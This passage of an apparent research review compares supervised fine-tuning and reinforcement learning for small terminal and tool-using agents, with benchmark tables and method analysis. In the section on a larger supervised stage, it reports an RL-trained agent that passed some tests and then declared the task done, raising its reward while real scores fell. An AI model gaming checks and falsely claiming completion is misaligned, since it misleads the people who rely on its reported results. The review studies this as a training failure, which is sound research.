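Negative headroom doesn't prove that RL will fail either. Suppose an agent encounters two pages equally often. On the first, greedy decoding succeeds and sampling succeeds 60% of the time. On the second, greedy decoding fails and sampling succeeds 20% of the time. The greedy average is 50% and the sampled average is 40%, so the headroom is −10 points. Yet a group of eight attempts at the second page contains at least one success 83% of the time, and GRPO can reinforce that success. If training makes the successful action the most likely one, the greedy score rises to 100%. The average hides this opportunity, so the headroom test should be run page by page. Gan and colleagues report only the average for their first grid, where greedy decoding failed 28 of the 55 episodes, some of which sampling may have solved.

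Gan and colleagues also tested the screen on the same benchmark and model family they had derived it from. They acknowledge that another environment, such as the more realistic WebArena, might give a different result. The screen has a sensible rationale and has succeeded once, but it still needs a trial in which someone records the headroom of a new set of tasks before testing where RL helps.

### Does RL create ability or make success more frequent?

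The headroom argument assumes that RL can only make the agent more reliable at things it already does occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether that is true in general, a dispute that began with mathematics and coding models.

The usual measure is pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the standard estimate is

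pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. With two successes in ten attempts, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. A small *k* measures reliability, and a large *k* comes closer to measuring whether the model can solve the task at all. The two can move in opposite directions. A model that solves every task 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@64 of 99.9%. If training makes it perfect on half the tasks and hopeless on the rest, both figures become 50%.

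*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported this kind of crossing across several model families and RL algorithms. The RL-trained models did better than their base models at small *k* but worse at large *k*, and the base models could already produce the RL models' solutions. In contrast, training on a stronger model's outputs, which is a form of SFT, added new ways of reasoning. On this view, SFT expands what an agent can do, and a later RL stage makes it do those things more often.

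Later work has mostly agreed. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published RL models, 18 of them with 7 billion parameters or fewer, with the models they started from. All the starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning, and distillation from stronger models had widened what several could do, so this is close to a test of RL after SFT. Yang split each gain into three parts: finishing an answer within the length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries. The third part was at most 2.1 points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang sampled them again or read the solutions.

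The gains also tend to come on problems the model can already sometimes solve. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, followed a 7-billion-parameter model through RL on mathematics. Most of its improvement on 30 competition problems came from the easiest ones, and problems it had failed 32 times at the start mostly stayed unsolved. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the RL model solved 19, so the team cancelled a longer run.

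The choice of training problems may be part of the reason. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that training only on hard problems steadily raised the number of formerly unsolvable problems the model could solve within 128 attempts, though long training made it forget some easy ones. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) makes the strongest case that RL can add new ability. In a controlled puzzle setting, RL models reliably solved hard unseen problems within 16 attempts, while the base model almost never solved them in 1,024. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, but RL overtook it after it levelled off.

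Agents might differ from mathematics models because each action changes what the model sees next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a search tool. They trained one copy with SFT on 200 expert trajectories and another with GRPO on the same 200 questions. Comparison questions need two separate searches, while in bridge questions the second search depends on the first, such as finding a film's director before looking up the director's nationality. The table gives the number of questions, out of 100, that each agent solved at least once in 64 attempts.

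| Questions | Untrained | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do on bridge questions, but the evidence is thin. RL gained five questions and lost one relative to the untrained agent (exact McNemar test, *p* = 0.22). SFT "gained" five mathematics questions, more than RL's net gain of four on bridge questions, even though the training included no mathematics. The untrained agent may also have been able to solve some of RL's five already, since a question it solves 1% of the time will go unsolved in 64 attempts about half the time. The evidence for a difference between RL and SFT is stronger, since the RL agent solved nine bridge questions that the SFT agent did not, while the reverse was true of only one (*p* = 0.02).

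On a single attempt, the RL agent did slightly worse than the untrained one on bridge questions, at 33.5% against 36.3%. Most users give an agent only one attempt, so this RL run would not have helped them. SFT also cut the average number of different search sequences the agent tried per question from 40 to 15, while the RL agent averaged 45. The loss of variety after SFT could limit a later RL stage, but Zhai and colleagues did not run RL after SFT.

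The dispute matters less to developers than its intensity suggests. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) found that GRPO helped a software-repair agent more on easy tasks than on hard ones, which is the sharpening pattern. In the same paper, RL raised the agent's single-attempt success rate from 44% to 77% on tasks it had never trained on. Making occasional successes reliable can be very valuable, but once the agent reliably does everything it can do, further gains have to come from outside the RL stage.

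### Predicting where RL will help

If RL mainly makes existing successes more frequent, some measure of those successes should predict the gain. Two candidates are headroom and a success rate in the middle range, where *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented* (2025) also found training most effective. These measures can lead to different predictions. On Gan and colleagues' first grid, sampled success was about 35%, which suggests by the second measure that RL would help, at least if the tasks are similar in difficulty. RL still added nothing to the greedy score.

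Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?*, published in August 2026, compared cases of different difficulty and found that headroom alone is not enough for RL to help after SFT. Its task was structured generation, in which the model writes an output in a required format. No action changes what the model sees next, so the result applies to agents only by analogy. "Headroom" can also mean the distance to a perfect score, a much looser condition than sampling beating greedy decoding. *Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL Interplay*, a summary of a Carnegie Mellon study on synthetic reasoning tasks, similarly reports that RL extends what a model can solve only if earlier training left room for it and the RL problems are at the edge of the model's competence.

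*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) measured how good such predictions can be, using problems that two 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics models rarely solved. It covered 18 post-training runs, nearly all of them RL. Different runs from the same model largely improved on the same problems, so the improvements were predictable in principle. The starting model's success rate was a poor predictor of which problems improved, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.29. Even the best signals available before training, including a larger model's success rate, captured only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation. The study did not test the gap between sampling and greedy decoding, but that gap comes from the same kind of measurement.

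The gains from one earlier RL run, by a different group using a different recipe, predicted a new run's gains better than any of these signals did. The two models improved on largely different problems, so the earlier run has to start from the same model as the new one. Few developers of small agents will have such a run, but a short pilot run on their own fine-tuned agent may serve the same purpose and would also test the reward and the learning rate.

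## How the supervised stage changes what reinforcement learning adds

The demonstrations an agent imitates during SFT, and how long it trains on them, affect what RL can add later. Several experiments test this by keeping the RL stage the same and varying the SFT before it. A large gain from RL may only reflect a weak start, so final scores are a better basis than gains for choosing between SFT stages.

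### How long to train before RL

The most detailed evidence on how the amount of SFT affects later RL comes from mathematics. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They then ran RL from checkpoints saved during fine-tuning.

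They split the highest score an agent could reach into two parts:

*A* = *P*<sub>SFT</sub> + plasticity

*P*<sub>SFT</sub> is the score after SFT, and plasticity is the most that RL could still add with unlimited computation. The ceiling *A* has to come from extrapolation, so they fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores in each RL run. Leaving out a small offset that a few of the fits needed, the curve is

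*P*(*x*) = *P*<sub>SFT</sub> + (*A* − *P*<sub>SFT</sub>) / (1 + (*x*/*C*)<sup>−*B*</sup>)

where *x* is the computation spent on RL and *B* sets how steeply the score rises. When *x* equals *C*, the denominator is 2, so *C* is the computation needed for half of the total gain.

The table gives some results for the largest set of demonstrations. Scores are average percent accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

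| SFT computation (exaFLOPs) | Score after SFT | Plasticity | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.9 | 69.2 | 13.4 | 82.5 |
| 69.8 | 71.9 | 8.8 | 80.7 |
| 174.6 | 74.1 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| 349.2 | 76.5 | 6.6 | 83.1 |
| 698.4 | 77.3 | 6.7 | 84.0 |
| 1,047.6 | 77.7 | 5.4 | 83.1 |
| 1,365.8 | 76.2 | 7.8 | 84.0 |

Plasticity fell by about half early in SFT and then roughly levelled off, while the SFT score kept rising for much longer. Ding and colleagues therefore advise continuing SFT until it saturates, which they define as the loss on held-out demonstrations being within 2% of its minimum. On a set of 102,000 easy problems, plasticity collapsed when training went so far past that point that the held-out loss rose at least 10% above its minimum.

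The case for saturation in this model is weaker than Ding and colleagues' main comparison suggests. They contrast a ceiling of 80.7 at 69.8 exaFLOPs with 84.0 at 698.4, but the checkpoint at 34.9 exaFLOPs has a ceiling of 82.5, only 1.5 points below the best. The fitted curves typically differ from held-out scores by about 0.9 points, but the ceilings on a set of hard problems were 77.8, 82.8 and 80.3 at three successive checkpoints, which suggests that the extrapolation is less precise than that. The effect of more demonstrations is clearer. The best ceiling rose from 77.0 with 1,000 demonstrations to 79.7 with a random 102,000 and 84.0 with all 889,000.

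Starting RL early also takes much less compute. From the 34.9-exaFLOP checkpoint, the fitted curve reaches half of its gain after another 10 exaFLOPs, at a score of about 76. SFT alone needed roughly 350 exaFLOPs to match that score. This agrees with Vattikonda and colleagues' advice to start RL early on a limited budget.

The evidence for waiting until SFT saturates before starting RL is stronger for Llama-3.2-3B, where Ding and colleagues compared the best scores the model actually reached within 200 steps of RL. It reached 70.4% from a saturated checkpoint and 65.5% from the best earlier checkpoint. The 200-step limit favours checkpoints that need less RL, but RL alone raised the model only from 2.1% to 3.0%, so it needed the demonstrations. The best score with RL was only 2.7 points above the best SFT-only score of 67.7%.

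When RL starts from a saturated checkpoint, gains also depend on using a suitable RL method. When Ding and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO from a late checkpoint of the 7B model, its performance collapsed. A variant that discards groups of attempts with identical rewards raised the score from 76.9% to 78.1%.

Agents may need a different balance for several reasons. An agent has to recover from its own mistakes, and more SFT on a teacher's successful attempts doesn't teach that. Agent developers also tend to have far fewer demonstrations, and SFT reaches its limit early on small sets. The *OpenThoughts-Agent* experiments, for example, used sets of 10,000. Finally, agents usually start from instruct models, which have general abilities that long SFT can damage. Ding and colleagues started from a base model, and suggest this is why long SFT improved its performance on science questions outside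 the training data, when other researchers had found harm.

### Unequal starts that finish together

The type of demonstration can matter as much as the amount. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads text and images, to answer questions about charts, photographs and diagrams. The model could use tools to zoom in on part of an image or run Python code. They built three sets of 2,000 demonstrations with roughly equal amounts of text. Each set had 1,500 trajectories that used tools and the same 500 that did not. The tool-using trajectories made one call in the Low set, two or three in the Medium set, and at least four in the High set.

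All three versions then went through the same 32 GRPO updates on the same questions, with a reward only for a correct final answer. The table shows the percentage of 6,431 test questions answered correctly with and without tools, and the percentage on which the agent used a tool when tools were available.

| Demonstrations | Stage | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy without tools | Questions using a tool |
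|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | After SFT | 59.3 | 59.7 | 67.7 |
| Low | After RL | 67.7 | 67.7 | 75.0 |
| Medium | After SFT | 47.4 | 62.1 | 58.5 |
| Medium | After RL | 67.7 | 70.6 | 20.8 |
| High | After SFT | 43.5 | 63.5 | 50.6 |
| High | After RL | 66.2 | 68.9 | 5.4 |

With tools available, the Low version scored almost 16 points higher than the High version before RL and less than two points higher after it. RL added 8.3 points to the Low version and 22.8 to the High version, but the larger gain didn't produce a better agent. A paper that reported only the High version would make the gain from RL look almost three times as large as one that reported only the Low version.

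After SFT, having tools lowered the High version's accuracy by 20.1 points because it used them badly. After RL, having tools lowered it by only 2.7 points. This smaller loss accounts for 17.4 of the 22.8 points the High version gained from RL, and better answers without tools account for the other 5.4. In the Low version, nearly all of the gain came from better answers without tools. RL improved the High version mainly by teaching it to stop calling tools, although the pipeline was meant to produce a tool-using agent.

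Hu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of RL on one question. Let *I* be the share of attempts that use a tool, *C* the success rate of those attempts, and *D* the success rate of the rest. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *I*(1 − *I*)(*C* − *D*)

If half the attempts use a tool, and 40% of those succeed, compared with 60% of the rest, tool use changes at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.05, so it declines. RL can therefore remove a skill the developer wanted if the agent is still bad at it, even if more practice would have made the skill useful.

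The model explains the fall in tool use better than it explains the similar final scores. It also predicts that overall accuracy *A* grows at the rate *A*(1 − *A*), which keeps the log-odds gap constant between two versions that start at different accuracies. Applied roughly to the average scores, this would put the High version at about 52% by the time the Low version reached 67.7%, but the High version reached 66.2%. The model treats each question separately, whereas a real network that learns to avoid a bad tool call on one question probably avoids it on others too.

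Because all three versions had the same RL stage, the differences in tool use must come from SFT or from chance. The three sets of demonstrations also differed in how much reasoning came before each call, averaging 623 tokens in the Low set and 161 in the High set, so the experiment can't show which feature of the demonstrations was responsible. It also had no RL-only arm, so it can't show whether RL added more after SFT than it would have added to the instruct model.

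### Starts that leave a lasting difference

Models that start RL from different supervised training can end with different scores. Hu and colleagues filtered the High set, keeping the demonstrations with the most reasoning before each call until they had a quarter of the original text. They trained on this subset for four passes instead of one, to keep the total amount of training similar. After the same RL, the model trained on the subset scored 69.8%, compared with 66.2% for the one trained on the full High set. Over three training seeds, the averages were 69.6% and 67.5%, so the main run overstated the difference, but the subset led to a higher score with every seed.

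More RL did not close the gap, which was still 3.2 points after 64 updates. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B also benefited from the filtered set, gaining 1.7 points. Without tools, the two 7B versions scored almost the same, at 68.6% and 68.9%. With tools, the filtered version gained 1.2 points while the other lost 2.7. The better demonstrations therefore seem to have taught the model to use tools well enough for RL to reward it.

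Two further tests help identify the cause. A random subset matched to the filtered one in sources, tools, number of calls and length scored 68.4%, so the mix of examples explains part of the improvement. In the other test, Hu and colleagues took the half of the High set's text with the most reasoning before each call and cut out the middle of that reasoning, leaving the questions, calls and answers unchanged. The score after RL fell from 67.9% to 65.9%. This is more direct evidence that the reasoning itself matters, although the shortened version trained for twice as many passes, which could also have affected the score.

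A model's score after SFT is a poor guide to which checkpoint to use for RL. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. As Ding and colleagues summarise it, a model that has overfitted to its demonstrations can score well after SFT and then fail to improve during RL. Hu and colleagues cite a similar finding from *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which a stronger SFT checkpoint ended up worse than a weaker one after identical RL.

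In the mathematics results, longer SFT on only 1,000 demonstrations raised the model's score from 68.6% to 74.1%, while its fitted ceiling went from 77.0% to 76.4%. The drop is too small to show that SFT did harm, but the 5.5-point gain evidently did not raise the ceiling. One likely reason is that longer SFT makes the model more consistent from one attempt to the next, so RL has fewer groups with both correct and incorrect attempts to learn from.

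Ding and colleagues suggest the held-out SFT loss as a better guide. Demonstration sets with a lower minimum loss tended to have a higher ceiling (correlation −0.92). However, the larger sets had both lower losses and higher ceilings, so this correlation doesn't show that the loss can be used to pick the best of several sets of the same size.

### Demonstrations that show consequences

If ordinary demonstrations leave an agent unprepared for its own mistakes, the SFT stage could include some of those mistakes. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to do this without rewards. At each state in an expert's trajectory, the agent tries several actions of its own and records what happens. For instance, an agent booking a flight might enter an invalid date and see an error message.

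They tried two ways of learning from these records. In implicit world modelling, the agent first learns to predict the next state *s*′ from the current state *s* and the action *a*, by minimising

L = − Σ log p<sub>θ</sub>(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

The agent then trains on the expert's actions with ordinary SFT. In self-reflection, the agent compares its own action and the result with the expert's choice, writes out why the expert's choice was better, and trains on that explanation together with the expert's action.

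Both early-experience methods beat plain imitation across eight environments, including web navigation and multi-turn tool use. Zhang and colleagues then ran RL in the environments that had a reliable reward, and agents with early experience finished well ahead of those that had only imitated the expert. *Beyond Corrected Actions* reports a similar result for a customer-service agent trained on written critiques before RL.

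This supports the idea that the kind of SFT has a lasting effect on agents. It doesn't show that RL added more after early experience, because those agents started from higher scores. They also had more training data, since the recorded actions can outnumber the expert's by up to ten to one. Developers hope RL will let agents learn from their own actions, but the supervised stage may already provide some of that learning, which would leave RL with less to add.

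Demonstrations can also show no real consequences. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, an anonymous ICLR 2026 submission, compared two kinds of demonstration for agents that solve mathematics problems by running code. Stitched demonstrations are long written solutions with some steps replaced by code and its output. Real demonstrations are recordings of a larger model solving the problem with the tool from start to finish. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 32 attempts per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

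| Model and test | Untrained, with tools | After stitched demonstrations | After real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 17.9 | 4.4 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 16.3 | 3.7 | 29.8 |

The stitched set barely changed the 7B model and made the 4B model much worse. The real demonstrations might be better because they show the teacher deciding when to run code, checking the output and recovering from errors. However, the two sets also came from different problems and teachers.

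These scores come from before RL. The paper calls the real demonstrations a much stronger starting point for RL, but it reports RL only from that start. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, RL almost erased a 16-point difference, so low scores before RL don't prove that a model will score low afterward. The stitched start does look less promising on another measure. After it, the 4B model solved only 22% of the AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 73% after real demonstrations. On problems this hard, most of its groups of attempts would contain no success for GRPO to reinforce.

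RL added a great deal after SFT, but how much depended on the RL method. The 4B model rose from 29.8% to 68.1% on AIME 2025, a gain of 38 points, with a version of GRPO that allows larger increases in probability and penalises overlong answers. With a more conservative version, starting from the same SFT checkpoint, it peaked at 40.9%, a gain of 11 points. The 7B model hardly improved until the researchers removed problems it always or never solved and adjusted the mix of difficulties. How much a model can still improve after SFT therefore depends on the model, the RL method and the training tasks, not on SFT alone.

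Even the 38-point RL gain may overstate how much the model improved. Before any further training, the 4B instruct model scored 47.4% on the same test without tools. If the two test set-ups are comparable, the first 17.6 points of the gain only brought the agent back to that score.

### Recovering abilities that SFT damaged

RL after SFT may often do this kind of repair. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) studied it with a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In a second test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, so a model that has learned only the training rule will fail.

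During SFT, accuracy under the training rule kept rising, but accuracy under the changed rule peaked early and then fell. For Llama-3.2-11B, which is just above the small range, it fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and RL raised it to 15.4%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it fell from 19.7% to 17.1%, and RL recovered the whole loss. The percentages are consistent with a test of 234 questions, which would mean Qwen lost and regained only six correct answers. The Llama result is more convincing, although RL recovered about 75% of the loss, not the 85% the paper reports.

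*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), a fuller follow-up, ran RL from many points along Llama's SFT run. RL restored lost accuracy only from checkpoints between steps 420 and 1,200, when the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of problems under the training rule. Outside that range, too many attempts earned the same reward for RL to work well. These runs used PPO, but GRPO has the same limit because it needs groups with both successes and failures.

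Their explanation for the recovery is that SFT accepts only the demonstrated solution. Many hands of cards have several correct answers, and SFT makes the undemonstrated ones less likely. RL rewards any correct answer, so it can make them more likely again. Agent tasks usually have many valid solutions too, so SFT and RL could plausibly have the same effects there.

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and tested them on six general benchmarks covering science, broad knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness. The general scores below are averages over single attempts, whereas the mathematics scores count a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds.

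| Model and test | Best general checkpoint during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, mathematics | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| 3B, general | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |
| 7B, mathematics | 59.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 |
| 7B, general | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

RL hardly changed the mathematics scores, though allowing several attempts can hide an improvement in reliability. On the general tests, it recovered 36% of the 3B model's average loss and 85% of the 7B model's. Much of the 7B model's recovery came from two knowledge tests on which it ended above its earlier peak, so the average overstates how much RL repaired. The model's instruction-following score fell from 61.4 to 52.1 during SFT and was only 52.3 after RL. For an agent that must follow a user's instructions, that remaining loss may matter more than the average.

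Both papers conclude that RL mostly restores abilities and rarely takes the model past its best SFT checkpoint. That comparison is somewhat unfair to RL, because Jin and colleagues compared the end of an RL run with the best of many SFT checkpoints. They picked that checkpoint by its score on the general tests, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance.

None of these repair experiments trained an agent, but Qian and colleagues' 7B tool-calling model showed the same pattern on API-Bank. A developer can check for this damage by testing saved SFT checkpoints on tasks outside the demonstrations. They can't detect it from the training loss, which kept falling in the card game while accuracy under the changed rule got worse. If an earlier checkpoint does better on those tasks, going back to it takes far less compute than an RL stage.

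## Stage-by-stage results from published agents

Teams that release a small agent often report its score after each training stage, though few run all four arms. The most evidence comes from terminal agents, because several teams have trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, and tested it on Terminal-Bench. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks that people wrote and checked, in areas such as software engineering, security and machine learning. Before any agent training, Qwen3-8B solves only about 1.5% to 3% of the tasks.

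### The same RL recipe on three models

Gandhi and colleagues generated their 3,255 training tasks automatically. A language model wrote each task and its tests, and they kept the task if OpenAI's o3 passed in at least one of 16 attempts. They ran the same PPO training on two instruct models and on a version of Qwen3-8B that another team had fine-tuned with GLM-4.6 as the teacher. The table gives success rates in percent.

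| Starting model | Generated tasks, before → after RL | Gain | Terminal-Bench 2.0, before → after RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 4.0 → 18.2 | +14.2 | 0.0 → 2.2 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 10.7 → 53.3 | +42.6 | 2.2 → 3.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, after SFT | 42.6 → 59.0 | +16.4 | 1.1 → 6.7 | +5.6 |

On new tasks from the same generator, RL added much less to the fine-tuned agent than to Qwen2.5-7B. It also removed a smaller share of the fine-tuned agent's remaining failures, 29% compared with 48% for Qwen2.5-7B. On Terminal-Bench, the fine-tuned agent gained the most, although its 5.6 points amount to only five tasks. On a third test, which includes general software engineering, RL added 4.6 points to Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.5 to the fine-tuned agent.

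Gandhi and colleagues conclude that demonstrations and RL complement each other. The Terminal-Bench scores fit that conclusion, but the three starting models differ, and no run applied the same RL to Qwen3-8B without the demonstrations.

The fine-tuned agent's starting score of 1.1% is surprisingly low, since other teams measured higher scores for Qwen3-8B with no agent training. A format mismatch may be partly responsible. Yao and colleagues describe the agent's demonstrations as structured replies that can hold several commands, written for the Terminus-2 harness (the program that passes an agent's commands to the terminal and returns the output). Gandhi and colleagues' harness expects one command per turn. Some of the gain from RL could therefore come from adapting to the new format, although the agent already solved 42.6% of the generated tasks in that format before RL.

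### What RL added to OpenThoughts-Agent

Raoof and colleagues ran all four arms on Qwen3-8B. The SFT stage used trajectories of GLM-4.7 repairing software bugs. The RL stage used RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. It rewarded an attempt only if it passed every test. The RL tasks were short programming puzzles, each answered with a single Python function. The table shows results on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and on TBLite, a set of 100 easier terminal tasks.

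| Test | Untrained | RL only | SFT only | SFT then RL | RL gain on instruct model | RL gain after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 5.3 | 1.0 | 23.7 | 35.7 | −4.3 | +12.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 13.5 | +0.4 | +6.8 |
| TBLite | 1.3 | 7.8 | 14.8 | 16.0 | +6.5 | +1.2 |

On SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, RL either didn't help or did harm without SFT, but clearly helped after it. This is the strongest form of stacking, in which the demonstrations make RL possible. TBLite shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because it awards partial scores and the RL-only agent learned to get further into tasks without learning to finish them.

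The gain on Terminal-Bench is probably smaller than the one in the table. Two near-repeats of the RL run scored 8.6 and 12.4, compared with 13.5 for the original run. Averaged over all three runs, the gain is 4.8 points on Terminal-Bench and 10.5 on SWE-bench.

The choice of RL tasks mattered even more. Raoof and colleagues ran the same RL stage from the same SFT checkpoint on eight task sources. The checkpoint averaged 15.1 on the three tests. RL on the programming puzzles raised this to 21.7, and two other sources raised it to 17.4 and 16.2. The remaining five ended between 14.1 and 15.6, and the median source added about 0.3 points. RL added nothing when it used one of those five, the collection of bug repairs that the SFT demonstrations had come from.

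The results also show that tasks can suit one stage and not the other. In a separate comparison of 95 sources of SFT demonstrations, the programming puzzles ranked 85th. A developer who picks RL tasks because they were a good source of demonstrations could easily conclude that RL doesn't work.

Raoof and colleagues conclude that "undertrained" SFT models gain more from RL. The four arms only partly support this, since they show that a moderate amount of SFT is better than none but include no RL run from a more thoroughly fine-tuned checkpoint.

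### A larger supervised stage

Results from RIVER, the training recipe of Yao and colleagues, provide some evidence that RL can still add gains after a large SFT stage, in this case one with 78,000 trajectories. Qwen3-8B averaged 5.7 on four terminal benchmarks before this training, 12.5 after SFT, and 19.4 after both SFT and RL, all in the same harness. Each stage added about seven points. The gain from RL ranged from 3.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 10.5 on TBLite.

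The recipe removes RL tasks with faulty tests and slightly penalises the agent for repeating itself. When Yao and colleagues instead ran RL on 3,500 tasks drawn at random from the unfiltered Tmax collection, the average rose 5.2 points to 17.7. The full recipe added another 1.7 points.

The variety of the demonstrations also affected how much RL helped. Yao and colleagues compared two SFT sets of about 13,600 trajectories each. One came mainly from shell commands and bug reports, the same two sources used to fine-tune the agent in *Endless Terminals*. The other covered a wider range of skills, such as running Python and installing software. Agents trained on the two sets scored about the same after SFT, but the one trained on the broader set did much better after RL.

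In an earlier experiment, RL made the narrowly trained agent worse. The reward gave credit for each test passed, plus a bonus for passing them all. Training reward rose while scores on the outside benchmarks fell, and the attempts became shorter. Yao and colleagues found that the agent was satisfying some of the tests and then declaring the task done. When they repeated the experiment on the broadly trained agent, with the same tasks and reward, RL improved the benchmark scores.

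### What the RL stage changed in the agents

Yao and colleagues looked for the source of the gain by listing 60 low-level skills, such as running a test suite, and having GPT-5.4 mark which ones appeared in each attempt. Skills that were rare before RL stayed rare afterwards, and skills that tended to appear together still did. The main change was in which skills the agent used on which task. This fits the view that RL mostly helps a model make better use of what it can already do, at least for the skills on the list.

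The agent's habits predicted success better than its skills did. Yao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 12 habits, such as repeating a command or checking the result before finishing. Given one successful and one failed attempt, the classifier rated the successful one higher 74% of the time. A classifier that used skills did so about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

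They then tested whether changing two of these habits would help. Penalising repetition raised the average score, which fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding of loops of repeated commands in 39% of their best agent's failures on Terminal-Bench. Rewarding the agent for checking its work made it check more often but did not raise its score, even though checking was the best single predictor of success. Agents may check more when a task is going well.

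RL doesn't always change an agent's behavior in the same direction. After RL on programming puzzles, Raoof and colleagues' agent took an average of 53 turns per attempt, up from 40, and made 31% more tool calls. On the 100 SWE-bench tasks, it solved 18 that it had failed before and failed one that it had solved. Late in the puzzle training, attempts became so long that about 80% ran out of time, and reward collapsed. RL on a different source of tasks made attempts shorter, with fewer tool calls and less self-correction.

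### Why the final scores cannot rank the methods

Two other 8-billion-parameter agents seem to allow a direct comparison of SFT and RL. In *SETA*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to Qwen3-8B without demonstrations and raised its average score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.1% to 10.7%. They compare it with Nemotron-Terminal-8B, which was trained only by SFT, on more than 254,000 trajectories, and scored 13.0%. The table includes these results with the others, but its Yao and Tmax rows use Terminal-Bench 2.1.

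| Agent | Training | Demonstrations | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raoof and colleagues | RL only | None | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Raoof and colleagues | SFT then RL | 10,000 | 6.7 | 13.5 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | SFT then RL | 15,000 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Shen and colleagues | RL only | None | 3.1 | 10.7 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | SFT only | Over 254,000 | 13.0 | No RL |
| Yao and colleagues | SFT then RL | 78,000 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
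| Tmax, 8B version | RL only | None | Not given | 6.0 |

The agents differ in much more than their training stages, so we can't safely conclude from the last column that RL alone beats SFT followed by RL in two cases out of three, or that SFT alone does nearly as well as anything else.

The harness alone makes a large difference. Before either team trained it, Qwen3-8B scored 1.5% in Raoof and colleagues' set-up and 3.1% in Shen and colleagues'. Limits on turns and time also vary. Some teams report an average over repeated tests, while others report the best result from several harnesses.

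The teacher matters as much as the number of demonstrations. When Raoof and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and changed only the teacher, the SFT agent's score on Terminal-Bench ranged from 3.8% to 8.6%. The agent scored lowest when trained on demonstrations from GPT-5.3-Codex, even though that model had the best benchmark results of the five teachers. An SFT-only result is therefore specific to its teacher and tasks, and an agent trained on a different dataset of the same size could score much higher or lower.

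Agents labeled "RL only" may still have learned with help from stronger models. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Shen and colleagues' training tasks. These agents never copy a stronger model's actions, but they depend on one for problems of suitable difficulty with reliable tests.

Papers can also label the same agent's training differently. Shen and colleagues list an earlier OpenThoughts agent as trained by RL, while Yao and colleagues describe it as trained by SFT and then RL. Someone relying on the first label would wrongly count the agent as a success for RL alone. Comparing scores before and after RL within one team's work avoids most of these problems, since the harness, the model and the test usually stay the same.

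### When RL fails without demonstrations

RL alone failed in Raoof and colleagues' experiment, which might suggest that Qwen3-8B needs demonstrations before it can learn terminal work. Yao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after running RL on three SFT agents and on the model without SFT, which finished last. Both teams rewarded only complete success, which a weak agent rarely achieves at first.

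Shen and colleagues overcame this difficulty with the same model. They removed the tasks that were too hard for the untrained model and trained on 560 of the rest. Their generator could also rewrite a task to suit the model. On 505 tasks it made easier, the median share of tests Qwen3-8B passed rose from 6% to 38%.

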